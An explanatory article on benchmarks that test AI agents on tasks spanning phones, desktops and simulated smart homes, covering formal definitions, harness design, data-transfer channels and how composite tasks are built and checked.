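# Cross-environment tasks for AI agents: how benchmarks test work that spans several devices, applications or machines

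## What a cross-environment task is and why such tasks arise

A cross-environment task is a single request that an AI agent can fulfil only by working in more than one digital environment. For example, an agent might have to read a verification code on one phone, look up a contact on a second phone, then fill in and submit a form in a desktop computer's browser. *DevicesWorld* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to introduce a collection of 6,140 tasks for phones, Linux desktops and simulated smart homes.

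An agent is a system built on an AI model that observes a digital environment and acts in it over many steps. In the example, the two phones and the desktop are three separate environments. Each has a state, meaning everything on it at a given moment, including the text messages on the first phone, the address book on the second and the empty form on the desktop. The agent never sees the whole state. It gets an observation, usually a screenshot, which shows the code only once the right message is open. To open the message, the agent performs an action, such as tapping a particular spot. On the desktop, it would click with a mouse instead. A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks and the software that prepares the devices and scores each attempt, so that different agents face the same test.

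In this task, only the agent connects the three devices. It reads the code on the first phone and types it into the form, so if it gets a digit wrong, the form is sent with the wrong code.

### Why work crosses environments

The most obvious reason cross-environment tasks arise is that data, accounts and functions are in different places. Phones hold text messages, contacts, calendars and location, as Li and colleagues point out, while desktops hold documents, spreadsheets and code, and a smart home has its own sensors and switches. Another of their examples schedules an action in the home using a calendar on a phone, a spreadsheet on a desktop and the current state of household appliances, which are not all available on any single device.

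Researchers in human-computer interaction were studying how people work across devices long before anyone tested agents on it. By 2019 there was enough research for *Cross-Device Taxonomy* (Brudy, Holz and colleagues, 2019) to survey. *Understanding Multi-Device Usage Patterns* (Yuan, Henry Riche and colleagues, 2022) later documented workflows spread over several devices during the shift to remote work. The numbers most relevant to agent benchmarks come from an older diary study, which Jokela wrote with Jarno Ojala and Thomas Olsson in 2015 and reprinted in *Studies on Multi-Device Usage Practices and Interaction Methods* (2018). For a week, fourteen people in Southern Finland, who actively used an average of 7.9 devices each, recorded occasions when they used several devices together. The researchers asked them for a complete record on at least three of the days. After splitting some entries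 and discarding others, the researchers had 123 cases.

In 37% of those cases, the person changed devices partway through one task. In the other 63%, several devices were in use at once. Of these simultaneous cases, 44% involved one task spread over several devices, such as preparing a presentation on a laptop with the notes open on a tablet. Another 43% involved one device using another's screen, keyboard or network connection, and the rest were unrelated activities done side by side. Counting both the device changes and the tasks spread over several devices, one task involved work on more than one device in about 65% of all cases.

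These percentages are shares of multi-device episodes, the only kind the diarists recorded, so they can't be used to estimate how much of ordinary computer use needs two devices. The participants were also unusual, because the researchers chose people who owned and actively used several devices and who rated their own familiarity with information technology at 5.6 out of 7. The study aimed at qualitative insight and is strongest there, for instance in its account of how information travelled between devices. Often the devices offered no way to move a task, so people started again on the new device and copied what they needed by hand. One parent began a reply in a school's messaging system on a tablet, found that a text field would not scroll, e-mailed the text to themselves and finished on a laptop.

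People and agents do not cross devices for quite the same reasons, though. Jokela describes a person's choice as a trade-off between the effort of setting up a device and the effort of working on it. Suppose the present device costs effort $k_1$ per unit of work, a better one costs $k_2$, and switching costs $c$. With an amount of work $w$ left, switching pays when

$$c + k_2 w < k_1 w, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad w > \frac{c}{k_1 - k_2}.$$

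So people move a long e-mail from the phone to the laptop and leave a short one where it is. Most of these considerations don't apply to an agent, which can enter a whole paragraph on a phone in a single action and doesn't travel. The most relevant cases for agents are those in which the person had no choice, 17% of the 123, because the content was on another device, an application was missing or the battery had run out. Company rules can have the same effect by allowing an operation only on authorised machines. Agents will probably have to switch in more than 17% of cases, since a person may also want the result in a particular place. For example, someone who finds a recipe on a laptop but cooks from a tablet needs the recipe on the tablet, even if an agent moves it there.

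For *Continuity in Multi-Device Interaction*, Raptis, Kjeldskov and Skov (2016) collected 3,361 online comments about Apple's Continuity, a set of functions that lets a person start an e-mail on an iPhone and finish it on a Mac, for example. They analysed the 1,603 comments left after removing brand quarrels, jokes and simple technical questions. Troubleshooting made up 39% of the difficulties they classified, and exclusion from the functions another 23%. Privacy made up under 8%, and included families who shared an account and got each other's messages, and a university supervisor whose phone calls popped up on a screen that students were watching. Because people who post in such threads mostly have a problem to report, the study shows what goes wrong when software carries activities between devices, but not how many people need software to do this.

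Brudy, Budiman and colleagues report a 2018 laboratory experiment in *Investigating Practices When Using an Overview Device in Collaborative Multi-Surface Trip-Planning*. Forty people in groups of four used tablets to plan a seven-hour day trip through London. Some groups had an extra tablet with a summary map, some had the summary on their own tablets and some had no summary. Groups with a summary tried out more routes and timings, and the separate tablet led people to cooperate more closely. This is decent evidence that an additional device can help a group, but it doesn't show how often one person's request spans several devices, because the researchers chose the devices.

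*JarvisGUI* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that spans Android, Windows and Ubuntu, and cites all three studies for the statement that users routinely coordinate actions across smartphones, personal computers and servers. The diary study shows that some people coordinate actions across devices in an ordinary week. But the three studies' samples are not enough to support "routinely", and none of the studies looked at servers.

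### The definition

*CRAB* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), first released in 2024, introduced the idea to agent testing and describes itself as the first benchmark framework for cross-environment tasks. It gives two reasons for wanting such tasks. They are realistic, because people use several devices to get things done. They are also demanding, because the agent has to plan actions for each environment and remember what it must take from one to the next. Only the realism argument relies on the human studies, since the tasks' demands would be a reason to use them even if people seldom needed such work done.

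Xu and colleagues start from a single device and write it as

$$M_i = (S_i, A_i, T_i, O_i).$$

- $S_i$ is the state space, the set of all conditions the device can be in.
- $A_i$ is the action space, the set of everything an agent can do there: taps and swipes on a phone, clicks and key presses on a desktop.
- $T_i : S_i \times A_i \to S_i$ is the transition function. Given the present state and an action, it returns the next state.
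- $O_i$ is the observation space, the set of everything the agent might be shown, for instance all possible screenshots.

Mathematicians call this a partially observable Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action, and "partially observable" means that the agent sees less than the full state. The textbook version includes a reward, a number that measures how well the agent is doing. Xu and colleagues make the reward part of the task instead of the environment. That makes sense, because the same phone can be used for many tasks, and each defines success differently.

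A task is a triple $(\mathbf{M}, I, R)$, where $\mathbf{M}$ is the set of environments $M_1, \dots, M_n$, $I$ is the instruction in ordinary language, and $R$ is the reward function, which determines from the state of the environments whether the agent has carried out the instruction. The task is cross-environment if it requires operations in more than one of these environments.

The last piece describes whoever attempts the task. A policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to possible next moves, and here it has the form

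$$\pi\big((m, a) \mid (I, H, o_1, \dots, o_n)\big).$$

This is the probability of taking action $a$ in environment $m$, given the instruction $I$, the history of earlier actions $H$ and a current observation $o_i$ from every environment. The pair $(m, a)$ is important because the agent must choose an environment and an action together, whereas on a single device it chooses only the action. An otherwise correct tap is a mistake if the agent makes it on the wrong phone.

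The policy belongs to what Xu and colleagues call an agent system. They define an agent as one AI model with a fixed prompt and its own chat history. An agent system can be one agent or several that pass messages to each other, and the formula is the same in both cases.

The definition simplifies in at least two ways. $T_i$ returns exactly one next state, so in the model a phone changes only when the agent acts, whereas real phones can receive messages at any time. Each $T_i$ also covers only one environment, so the model leaves out the effects that devices can have on each other. Such effects are possible in CRAB's own benchmark, where the emulated Android phone and the Ubuntu desktop share one Google account. If the agent adds an entry to an online calendar from the desktop, it may appear on the phone automatically. This synchronisation makes it harder to tell whether a task requires both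 devices.

### The joint state, and the example in symbols

Li and colleagues keep this structure and add an explicit account of all the devices taken together. They write $d_1, \dots, d_n$ for the devices and $\tau(d_i)$ for the type of each one, which is Android, Linux or SmartHome. At step $t$ device $d_i$ has state $s_i^t$, and the joint state is the list

$$s^t = (s_1^t, \dots, s_n^t).$$

The policy works as it does in CRAB. At step $t$ the agent chooses to perform $a_t$ on $d_t$ with probability

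$$\pi\big((d_t, a_t) \mid (g, H^t, O^t)\big),$$

where $g$ is the user's goal (the same thing as $I$ above), $O^t$ collects the current observations from all devices, and the action must be one that the type of device $d_t$ supports. The environment then moves to

$$s^{t+1} = \mathcal{T}_{\tau(d_t)}(s^t, d_t, a_t).$$

This transition function takes the whole joint state as input, so an action on one device can now change another, which removes one of the idealisations. The richer history holds the observation, the device, the action and a result $r_t$ for every past step. Here $r_t$ is feedback from the last action, such as an error message, rather than a reward.

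The running example has three devices, so $n = 3$. Device $d_1$ is the phone with the code, $d_2$ is the phone with the contact, and $d_3$ is the Linux desktop, so $\tau(d_1) = \tau(d_2) = \text{Android}$ and $\tau(d_3) = \text{Linux}$. Suppose the form needs the code and the contact's telephone number. A simplified successful run looks like this.

| $t$ | Device | Action | Visible afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
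| 0 | $d_1$ | open the messages | list of messages |
| 1 | $d_1$ | tap the latest message | the code |
| 2 | $d_2$ | open the contacts | list of names |
| 3 | $d_2$ | tap the right name | the telephone number |
| 4 | $d_3$ | type the code into the form | form half filled |
| 5 | $d_3$ | type the number into the form | form complete |
| 6 | $d_3$ | click the submit button | confirmation |

Each action changes only one of the three components of the joint state. Phones 1 and 2 each stay as they were after their second action, so the final state is $s^7 = (s_1^2, s_2^4, s_3^7)$. The reward function must then check whether the submitted form contains the right code and the right number. The agent could also visit the second phone first, or alternate between the two, as long as it has both the code and the number before it submits.

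At step 4 the agent types a code that it found at step 1. If the message is still open on the first phone, the code is still part of $O^4$, since the observation covers all three devices. If the agent has closed the message, it has to get the code from the history or its own notes. Chen and colleagues observe that most existing agents for graphical interfaces expect a screenshot of one device at a time. Such an agent can no longer see the code once it turns to the desktop, so it can only get the code from the history.

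Each additional device adds to the number of available actions and multiplies the number of joint states. With 20 possible actions on each of three devices, the agent has 60 pairs $(d, a)$ to choose from. If each device has a thousand states, the three together have a billion joint states, and real devices have far more than a thousand states each. The agent doesn't have to consider all of these, but it does have to keep track of which one it is in.

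### Which tasks count

Benchmark designers decide what counts as an environment. In the framework of Xu and colleagues, it can be anything from a whole device to a single application such as a browser. It therefore helps to describe a cross-environment task by what the agent has to move between.

The simplest case is a cross-application task on one device. For example, an agent might save an e-mail attachment, open it in a spreadsheet program and put the total into a reply. The applications share a screen, a file system and normally a clipboard, so the agent can move data between them within the device. Such tasks are common even in benchmarks with other aims, and tasks in CRAB involve 1.84 applications on average.

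A phone and a desktop lack that common ground. Their screens look different, they require different actions, and a file on one is absent from the other until something transfers it. When the machines are all of one kind, the actions are the same, but the agent has to tell the machines apart. An agent with two Android phones can write the note correctly but save it on the wrong one. DevicesWorld tests this with tasks that use only one type of device, and its tasks can involve up to four devices. The running example has both difficulties, because the agent must tell two phones apart and also use a desktop that works differently from them.

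Chen and colleagues also distinguish tasks by whether they have dependencies, meaning that one part needs the output of another, which the triple $(\mathbf{M}, I, R)$ does not capture. Of their 150 composite tasks, 50 run across platforms with dependencies, 50 run across platforms without them, and 50 have dependencies but stay on one platform. In the second group, the instruction simply joins separate chores on separate devices. Both cross-platform groups satisfy the definition in CRAB, but only the group with dependencies requires anything to pass between devices, as the verification code must.

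Cross-environment testing differs from testing one agent on many platforms in turn. A multi-platform benchmark might give the agent one task on Windows, the next on Android and a third on a Mac. In the notation above, each of those tasks has an $\mathbf{M}$ with a single member, so an agent could do well on all of them without ever carrying information from one device to another. Chen and colleagues' comparison of earlier benchmarks lists the number of devices and cross-device execution in separate columns. In that comparison, ScreenSpot, which tests finding things in single screenshots, covers four devices but has no cross-device execution.

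The same table also marks CRAB as lacking cross-device execution, even though the definition comes from the CRAB paper. Of CRAB's 120 tasks, 73 need only the Ubuntu desktop, 29 need only the Android phone, and 18 need both. Chen and colleagues acknowledge those 18 in their text but object that they are too few and do not model realistic transfers of files and data between devices. They therefore describe their own study as the first systematic one of cross-device tasks for such agents. The table entry is too harsh, since CRAB does include cross-device tasks. But by number of tasks, CRAB is mostly a multi-platform benchmark in the sense just described, and an overall score on it mainly reflects work on one device at a time.

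### The single-environment benchmarks behind them

Li and colleagues built the phones of DevicesWorld on an earlier benchmark, AndroidWorld, and its Linux machines on another, OSWorld, and wrote the smart home themselves. OSWorld, by Tianbao Xie and colleagues, gives an agent open-ended tasks in a full desktop operating system, with applications, files, a browser and a command line. AndroidWorld, by Christopher Rawles and colleagues, does the same on an Android phone with 20 applications, and generates the details of each task afresh. Unlike tests that present one screenshot and accept one correct click, both let the agent work in a live system for as many steps as it needs, within a limit. A program then checks the state of that system, so any route to the right result counts. An OSWorld task may involve several applications, but it stays on one machine.

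## How several environments are run as one test

AndroidWorld runs one phone at a time and OSWorld one computer. The verification-code example needs two phones and a desktop, all controlled by the same agent. Software called the harness starts them together, passes observations and actions between them and the agent, and returns them to a known state before the next task. The harness's design affects what the test measures, because it determines what the agent can see and how data can move between devices.

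### One episode in DevicesWorld

Li and colleagues use a single controller to manage all the devices in DevicesWorld. At the start of a task, the controller reads which devices the task needs and creates them. DevicesWorld uses only the Ubuntu Linux environment from *OSWorld*, which also supports Windows and macOS.

Then the controller places the initial data, which in the running example are the message, the contact and the empty form. Setup can leave out something the agent needs, which makes the task impossible, or it can produce the required result in advance, so that an agent that does nothing passes. Li and colleagues check for both errors and repair or discard the affected tasks.

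The agent now receives the instruction and its first observations. The phones and desktops supply screenshots and details such as lists of the buttons and fields on the screen. The smart home supplies almost nothing unprompted. It simulates eleven kinds of appliance, from lights and curtains to washing machines and robotic vacuum cleaners, and the agent has to query them to learn their condition, capabilities and scheduled operations. Each query uses one of the 50 steps allowed in a run. The home can also move its simulated time forward, so a run can show the effect of an evening schedule without lasting until evening.

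The agent names a device in every action. The controller checks that this type of device supports the action, passes the action on, and returns a new observation with feedback. If the agent tries to run a terminal command in the smart home, it gets an error. But if it taps the wrong phone, the action passes the check because both phones accept taps, and the agent has to notice the mistake itself.

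The run ends when the agent declares the task complete or reaches a limit, and verifiers then inspect the devices. Afterward, the controller removes files, application data and home settings that the task created or changed. Li and colleagues test whether this cleanup removes the main traces of a task, and they describe the result as "reducing" leftover state, so some may remain. A leftover note, for example, could reveal an answer in a later task, or make a correct run fail because the verifier finds an extra note.

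More devices make this problem worse. If each device is clean after cleanup with probability $p$, independently of the others, a task with $n$ devices starts clean with probability $p^n$. With $p = 0.99$ and four devices, the maximum in DevicesWorld, that is about 0.96, so about one run in 25 would start with something left over. The 0.99 is only an illustration, as Li and colleagues don't report how often cleanup is incomplete.

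### Separate screens or a shared one

CRAB and JarvisGUI also give the agent a separate screen for each device. In *OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026), the agent instead sees a single desktop screen with the phone in a window. Of the benchmark's 300 tasks, 12 span two devices. The table compares how the four harnesses handle cross-device tasks.

| Benchmark | Devices | How the agent picks one | How the next task gets a fresh start | Main routes for data |
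|---|---|---|---|---|
| DevicesWorld | Android phones, Linux desktops, simulated home | names it with each action | cleanup removes what the task changed | the agent reads and re-enters them |
| CRAB | Android phone, Ubuntu desktop | names it with each action | snapshots | the agent, or a shared Google account |
| JarvisGUI | Android phone, Windows and Ubuntu desktops | names it with each action | new containers | network drive |
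| OS-Omni | Android phone with an Ubuntu or Windows desktop | clicks in its window | restored desktop, scripted phone reset | the agent's own choice, such as a synced clipboard |

Xu and colleagues run CRAB's Ubuntu desktop as a virtual machine, a complete computer simulated in software, and its phone in Google's Android emulator. A snapshot is a stored copy of a machine's entire state. Restoring it undoes every change made on that machine since the snapshot was taken, including any that a cleanup program would miss.

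CRAB also helps the agent locate items on the screen. One program finds the icons in each screenshot, another finds the text, and the harness numbers everything they find. The agent can then ask for a click on element 14 without working out where it is, but it has no number for a button that these programs miss. The two devices have separate lists of actions. Each action is a short Python function, and the harness turns the function's name and description into instructions for the agent. Adding a new kind of device therefore mostly means writing a few more functions.

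Chen and colleagues put each JarvisGUI device in a container, an isolated package of software that the harness can start from a saved checkpoint and delete after the task. The containers for Android, Windows and Ubuntu share a virtual network. They also share one set of actions, which the harness translates for each device, so a "click" becomes a mouse click on a desktop and a tap on the phone. The shared actions make it easier to connect different models, but the planning model still has to distinguish between the devices. It sees three screenshots, chooses a platform and picks from separate lists of phone and desktop actions.

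To save computing power, JarvisGUI takes only an initial screenshot of any device that a task doesn't need. An agent that tries to use that device gets a "device unavailable" error. This makes choosing the right device easier than in practice, because on a real phone the actions would go through and the agent might not discover its mistake for many steps.

In OS-Omni's cross-device tasks, a program called scrcpy displays the Android phone's screen in a window on the Ubuntu or Windows desktop. The agent gets one screenshot and operates both devices with a mouse and keyboard. It chooses only an action $a$, instead of the pair $(m, a)$ of environment and action introduced earlier, and the position of the click determines which device responds. Agents designed to take one screen at a time can therefore do these tasks without modification.

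On a shared screen, the phone and the desktop applications have to fit into one picture, by default 1,920 by 1,080 pixels. A large document window can cover the phone, and the agent must then bring the phone back into view before reading it. This setup also works only for devices that have a screen, so it couldn't include a home like the one in DevicesWorld, which the agent has to query.

### How data get from one device to another

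A transfer channel is the route by which data move between environments. The agent itself can be the channel, for example when it carries a verification code. How well this works depends on how much history the harness supplies. In DevicesWorld, the models tested directly receive a text record of the last ten steps. If such a model reads the code, closes the message and then spends fifteen steps looking for the contact, the record no longer contains the code unless a later entry repeats it.

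CRAB keeps only two turns of earlier messages. JarvisGUI's planning model receives the short plans it wrote for earlier steps, so it has access to a code it saw earlier only if it included the code in a plan. An agent can therefore fail to carry information forward because of a harness setting, even if the underlying model could have retained much more.

Existing files have to be transferred between devices another way. JarvisGUI uses a private network drive, which the agent operates through a web page. The instructions give the agent the drive's address, a user name, a password and a folder name. To send a file, the agent opens a browser, logs in, finds the folder and uploads the file through a menu. On the other device, it opens the page again and downloads the file.

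In one task that Chen and colleagues describe, the agent compares two text files on Ubuntu, sends the differences to the phone through the drive, adds a line there, sends the file back the same way and counts its lines on the desktop. Each transfer requires an upload and a download, so the agent has to use the drive's web page four times, twice with a mouse and twice by touch. Of the 442 subtasks in JarvisGUI's composite tasks, 65 are file transfers of this kind. An agent may therefore score low partly because it has trouble with one web page, and failed transfers are among the errors that Chen and colleagues find. They chose the drive over simulated USB sticks and Bluetooth, whose software they consider unstable.

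OS-Omni lets the agent choose how to move data between devices. In a typical cross-device task, the agent edits a file in Markor, a notes application on the phone, moves it to the desktop and uses it to build a document in LibreOffice. It then sends results back to the phone, for example as a note or calendar events. The agent can use a synced clipboard to copy text on the phone and paste it on the desktop. This takes far fewer actions than transferring a file through a network drive, so more of the test concerns the work before and after the transfer.

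OS-Omni forbids agents from using the Android Debug Bridge, or adb, a developer's tool that lets a computer control a phone and exchange files with it. An agent could use adb to copy a file with one typed command, without touching the phone's interface. Any action that invokes or types "adb" or "scrcpy" fails the task. Shen and colleagues do not explain the rule, but without it the task could become a test of whether the agent knows the right command.

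The single-screen tasks replaced an earlier set that used separate virtual machines. Each of the older tasks had two stages, either Android then Windows or Windows then Linux. The agent worked on the first machine, the host computer running the benchmark moved the resulting file, and the second stage began on the other machine. The agent didn't have to transfer the file or decide when to change devices.

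Shen and colleagues justify the new design by saying that it offers "a unified interaction surface" and needs neither separately controlled machines nor transfers by the host. Their argument is mainly about simplicity, and they report no experiment comparing the two versions. The change makes the tasks more demanding because the agent is now responsible for the transfer, but it also narrows them, since both devices appear on one screen and respond to the same mouse.

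These differences make it risky to compare scores across the benchmarks. An agent that is bad at using web forms could score poorly in JarvisGUI and much better in OS-Omni, even though its ability to plan work across devices is the same in both.

### Licences, memory and time

Chen and colleagues leave out macOS and iOS because the licences restrict running these systems in virtual machines. Shen and colleagues include both, but users need Apple hardware to run those tasks and have to activate Windows themselves. The Apple tasks in OS-Omni each use only one device, and none of the four benchmarks has a cross-device task with an iPhone or a Mac.

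Running several operating systems at once takes a lot of memory. Chen and colleagues ran three evaluations in parallel on two Linux machines with 128 gigabytes of memory each. Running one evaluation at a time takes less memory, but the machine still needs KVM, a part of Linux that speeds up virtual machines and that some cloud providers do not offer.

Time is probably the tighter limit. Xu and colleagues needed at least 30 hours on one machine to run a single agent through CRAB's 120 tasks. With at most 15 turns per task and 10 to 20 seconds per turn, the agent's steps account for no more than about

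$$120 \times 15 \times 20\ \text{s} = 36{,}000\ \text{s} = 10\ \text{hours}.$$

Xu and colleagues don't explain the other 20 hours. Restoring and preparing the machines may well have taken much of that time, since Chen and colleagues report that starting containers from cold typically takes 30% to 50% of an evaluation's time. JarvisGUI reduces the wait by starting the next task's containers in the background while the current task is running.

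In DevicesWorld, the average run lasted between 4.5 and 12 minutes, depending on the agent. GPT-5.5 averaged 7.9 minutes, and at that rate, running all 6,140 tasks one after another would take almost 34 days. Li and colleagues instead tested their agents on a fixed selection of tasks. OS-Omni allows much longer runs. Its cross-device tasks have limits of 300 to 650 steps, with up to two minutes per step, so the longest could in principle last nearly 22 hours.

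### Live services and their substitutes

Restoring a device doesn't restore the online services it uses. Google's servers, for example, hold the contents of CRAB's shared Google account. Restoring a snapshot can remove a calendar entry from the phone, but the entry may return at the next synchronisation unless someone also clears the account. Other online information changes without any action by the agent. For tasks that depend on it, Xu and colleagues wrote programs that fetch the current value at scoring time and compare it with the agent's result. This keeps the expected answer up to date, but it doesn't help if a website changes its layout or stops working.

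Shen and colleagues built 18 applications to avoid these problems, and 180 of OS-Omni's 300 tasks use them. Nine imitate services such as a shop, a bank, a ride-hailing service and a travel agency, which would normally require an account, a payment or live data. The other nine run in a browser and stand in for specialised software such as a 3D editor and a network traffic analyser, which isn't available on every system.

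All the applications start from fixed data. The bank's current date, for example, is set to 1 June 2026, so "next Friday" means the same date in every run and a scheduled payment doesn't become overdue between tests. Before each task, the harness resets the application's records, adds whatever the task requires and confirms the starting state. The applications store their records locally, where a verifier can read them without relying on the final screen. They also log events such as orders and transfers, so a verifier can detect whether an agent has paid the same person twice.

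Imitation sites and controlled accounts make the tests somewhat less realistic. An agent that succeeds in an imitation shop may still fail in a real one, where stock, prices and page designs change. Controlled accounts can also remove a common reason to use a second device, such as getting a bank's verification code on a phone.

All 180 tasks that use the substitutes run on a single platform, so the substitutes have not yet helped to test work across devices. The 12 cross-device tasks rely on notes, office documents, to-do lists and calendars, which can work without an online service.

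## How task instructions are written and combined

The quickest way to write a cross-environment task is to join a phone task and a desktop task with "then". Guo, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic-to-Compositional Generalization for Mobile Agents with A New Benchmark and Scheduling System*, count 116 task templates in AndroidWorld and 369 in OSWorld, which would make nearly 43,000 pairs. They call this kind of task a "simple concatenation". If the parts depend on each other, they call it a "context transition". A "deep dive" also requires reasoning between the parts, such as adding up a list of expenses.

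To make the second half of a joined task depend on the first, a designer has to connect the two, and the connection can go wrong even if each half works well separately. Li and colleagues set three requirements for a finished task:

- The agent must be able to get all the information it needs from the instruction or from a device. In the verification-code example, the instruction has to make clear which contact to look up.
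- The devices must support every operation. A file can have the right extension and still be unreadable for the application that should open it.
- The instruction must agree with the verifiers, the programs that check the result. If a verifier accepts the contact's number only with a country code, and neither the instruction nor the form mentions one, a perfectly sensible run fails.

### Subtasks as building blocks

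Xu and colleagues build most of CRAB's tasks from small subtasks that they have already checked. They write each subtask as $(m, i, r)$, where $m$ is the environment, $i$ is the instruction and $r$ is a function that returns true if the subtask is complete and false otherwise. Each subtask does one thing in one environment and has clearly defined inputs and outputs. For example, downloading a file takes a web address as input and outputs the file's contents.

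The subtasks come from templates with blanks. In one template for the Ubuntu desktop, the agent must open a file in the text editor Vim, write some content, save and exit. The blanks are a file path and a message, and the output is a file path. To compose a task, the designer fills each blank with a handwritten value or links it to another subtask whose output has the same type. Each link becomes an arrow from the subtask that produces the value to the one that uses it.

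The result is a task graph, in which arrows connect subtasks without forming cycles. If no path of arrows connects two subtasks, the agent can do them in either order. Xu and colleagues also use the graph for scoring. UFO3, a system of agents for several devices, builds a similar graph during a run.

One of CRAB's composed tasks has two subtasks. The agent first combines a picture of a cat with a picture of a campus in the image editor GIMP and saves the result as a new file, then sets that file as the desktop background. The path of the new file fills a blank in the second subtask, so the task's graph has one arrow, from the first subtask to the second. GPT-4 drafted the descriptions of composed tasks from the subtasks' instructions, and people revised the drafts.

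Xu and colleagues wrote 17 Android templates and 19 Ubuntu templates for CRAB, and at least two experts checked each one. They composed 104 tasks from these 36 templates and made 16 more by hand for more complex situations that the templates could not easily describe. Chen and colleagues later described CRAB's 18 cross-device tasks as manually designed, but at least two of them must have been composed from templates, since CRAB has only 16 handmade tasks.

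In one cross-device task, the agent has to open the Tasks app on the phone, find the first incomplete item and carry it out. The item is a request to switch the Ubuntu desktop to dark mode. This task would be hard to compose from templates, because the designer chooses the subtasks in advance and the link between them passes on a value, such as a file path, rather than the next subtask itself. The composed instruction would normally mention dark mode, so the agent could skip the phone.

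### Types with an order

CRAB requires linked types to be identical, which makes it hard to decide how specific the types should be. If all files share one type, a photo can end up where the task needs a spreadsheet. If every format has its own type, a "copy this file" template needs a separate version for each format.

Chen and colleagues avoid this problem in JarvisGUI by putting the types in an order. They write $\tau_1 \preceq \tau_2$ if $\tau_1$ is a subtype of $\tau_2$, as an xlsx spreadsheet is of an ordinary file. Each task has input slots and output slots, and each slot has a name and a type. An output may fill an input if and only if

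$$\tau_{\text{out}} \preceq \tau_{\text{in}}.$$

A spreadsheet can therefore fill a slot for any file, but a file of unspecified format can't fill a slot for a spreadsheet, even if it is one. Unrelated types, such as spreadsheets and pictures, can't fill each other's slots.

Annotators wrote 118 basic tasks for JarvisGUI, 56 of them for Ubuntu, 38 for Windows and 24 for Android. An algorithm then combines basic tasks into a graph with at most $K$ tasks:

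1. Draw a task at random and put it in the graph.
2. List the unfilled inputs and the available outputs of all tasks in the graph, and draw one slot from the list.
3. Look for a task with a matching slot. If the drawn slot is an input, the new task needs an output that fits it. If the drawn slot is an output, the new task needs an input that accepts it.
4. If no task matches, stop. Otherwise, add the task and draw an arrow from the output to the input.
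5. If the two tasks run on different platforms, insert a transfer task between them, which moves the file to a temporary folder on the target device.
6. Go back to step 2 until the graph has $K$ tasks.

Each round attaches one new task with a single connection, so the graph can't contain a cycle. It also can't contain two subtasks that use the same result and both supply output to a later subtask. The algorithm attaches every task to an earlier one, so it can't have produced the 50 cross-platform tasks in JarvisGUI that have no dependencies. Chen and colleagues presumably joined those in some other way.

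Next, a program copies each output's value, often a file path, into the instruction and verifiers of the task that uses it. Finally, the language model Qwen3-32B rewrites the separate instructions as one text. Its prompt requires it to keep every procedural detail.

### A composition worked by hand

Suppose the collection contains these three tasks for a phone and a desktop. They are invented, but they follow JarvisGUI's format.

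| Task | Device | Instruction | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | phone | Save the spreadsheet from {sender}'s latest e-mail | contact | xlsx file |
| $b$ | desktop | Add up the "Cost" column of {sheet} and save the total as total.txt | xlsx file | txt file |
| $c$ | phone | Send {attachment} to Ben | any file | none |

With $K = 3$, not counting transfers, the algorithm might start with $b$. The graph then has one unfilled input, for an xlsx file, and one available output, a txt file. If the algorithm draws the input, it needs a task that produces an xlsx file. Task $a$ does, so the algorithm adds an arrow from $a$ to $b$. It also inserts a transfer $t_1$, because $a$ runs on the phone and $b$ on the desktop.

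In the next round, the algorithm might draw the txt output of $b$. Task $c$ accepts any file, and a txt file is a subtype of that, so $c$ joins the graph after a second transfer, $t_2$. The finished graph is

$$a \to t_1 \to b \to t_2 \to c.$$

Nothing in the graph supplies the sender's name, so that slot keeps a default value, such as Anna. The combined instruction might read: "On the phone, save the spreadsheet from Anna's latest e-mail and transfer it to the computer. On the computer, add up the 'Cost' column, save the total as total.txt, transfer this file to the phone and send it to Ben."

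Suppose the collection also has a task $d$ that takes a photo on the phone. Linking $d$ to $b$ would require the agent to add up the "Cost" column of a photo. The algorithm never makes this link, because a picture is not a subtype of a spreadsheet.

### What the types miss

Types describe what kind of output a subtask produces, but not whether that output will still exist when another subtask needs it or whether anyone would want the result. One candidate task for JarvisGUI asked the agent to delete a screenshot and then to copy and transfer the same file. The file is of the right type for copying, but an agent that follows the instruction will already have deleted it. An agent that copies the screenshot before deleting it might leave every file where the verifiers require it to be, but would be ignoring the order it was given. Chen and colleagues rejected the task because they could not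 evaluate it.

A similar problem arises if one subtask saves a file and the next one moves it. JarvisGUI's verifiers check the devices only after the whole task ends, so the verifier for the first subtask may not find the file even though the agent completed both subtasks correctly.

To catch such cases, Chen and colleagues sampled 2,000 composed tasks and had another language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, rate each from 1 to 5 for realism, coherence and whether the result could be evaluated. The prompt includes examples of pointless combinations, such as sending a file from Android to Windows only to put it in the Recycle Bin. The researchers kept only tasks with full marks on all three scales. The benchmark contains 150 composed tasks, or 7.5% of the sample, but more may have received full marks, since the even split into three groups of 50 suggests that the researchers also selected for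 balance.

They then inspected 50 composed tasks and found 46, or 92%, fully correct. The other four had imprecise descriptions that could be ambiguous. With a sample this small, the true share of correct tasks could plausibly be anywhere from about 81% to 97%. One author reviewed each task and all the authors discussed unclear cases, so nobody outside the project checked the result.

Chen and colleagues also report a Cohen's kappa of about 0.92 between the model's filtering decisions and human judgements. Kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

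$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed share of agreements and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. The reported value can't come from 50 tasks that had all passed the filter. If the model accepted all 50 and people accepted 46, then $p_o$ and $p_e$ would both be 0.92 and kappa would be zero. The comparison presumably included tasks that the model had rejected, but Chen and colleagues don't say how many, so the 0.92 is hard to interpret.

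The basic tasks went through a different check. A person had to be able to complete each one within 20 steps from the instruction alone, and the verifiers had to report failure before the task and success afterwards. This catches broken tasks but doesn't show that the verifiers reject wrong results. In an example from Chen and colleagues' paper, the agent has to copy a PDF to the desktop as target.pdf, but the verifier checks only whether a file with that name exists there, so a copy of the wrong PDF would pass.

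### Designing the whole task at once

Li and colleagues mostly design each DevicesWorld task as a whole instead of assembling it from finished parts. They first sample a configuration, which specifies the devices, applications, file types and scenario, and whether the request is feasible. The verification-code example shows one possible configuration. In some tasks, the devices can't do what the user wants, and the agent has to report this.

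A language model turns the configuration into a concrete task. It writes the user's goal and specifies where the agent can find the information, what the agent must do with it and what should exist at the end. Every result that the verifiers check must follow from something the agent can see. A separate review then checks whether the request sounds natural, whether the task really uses each device and whether the instruction matches the evaluation. Li and colleagues repair faulty designs and discard any they can't make consistent.

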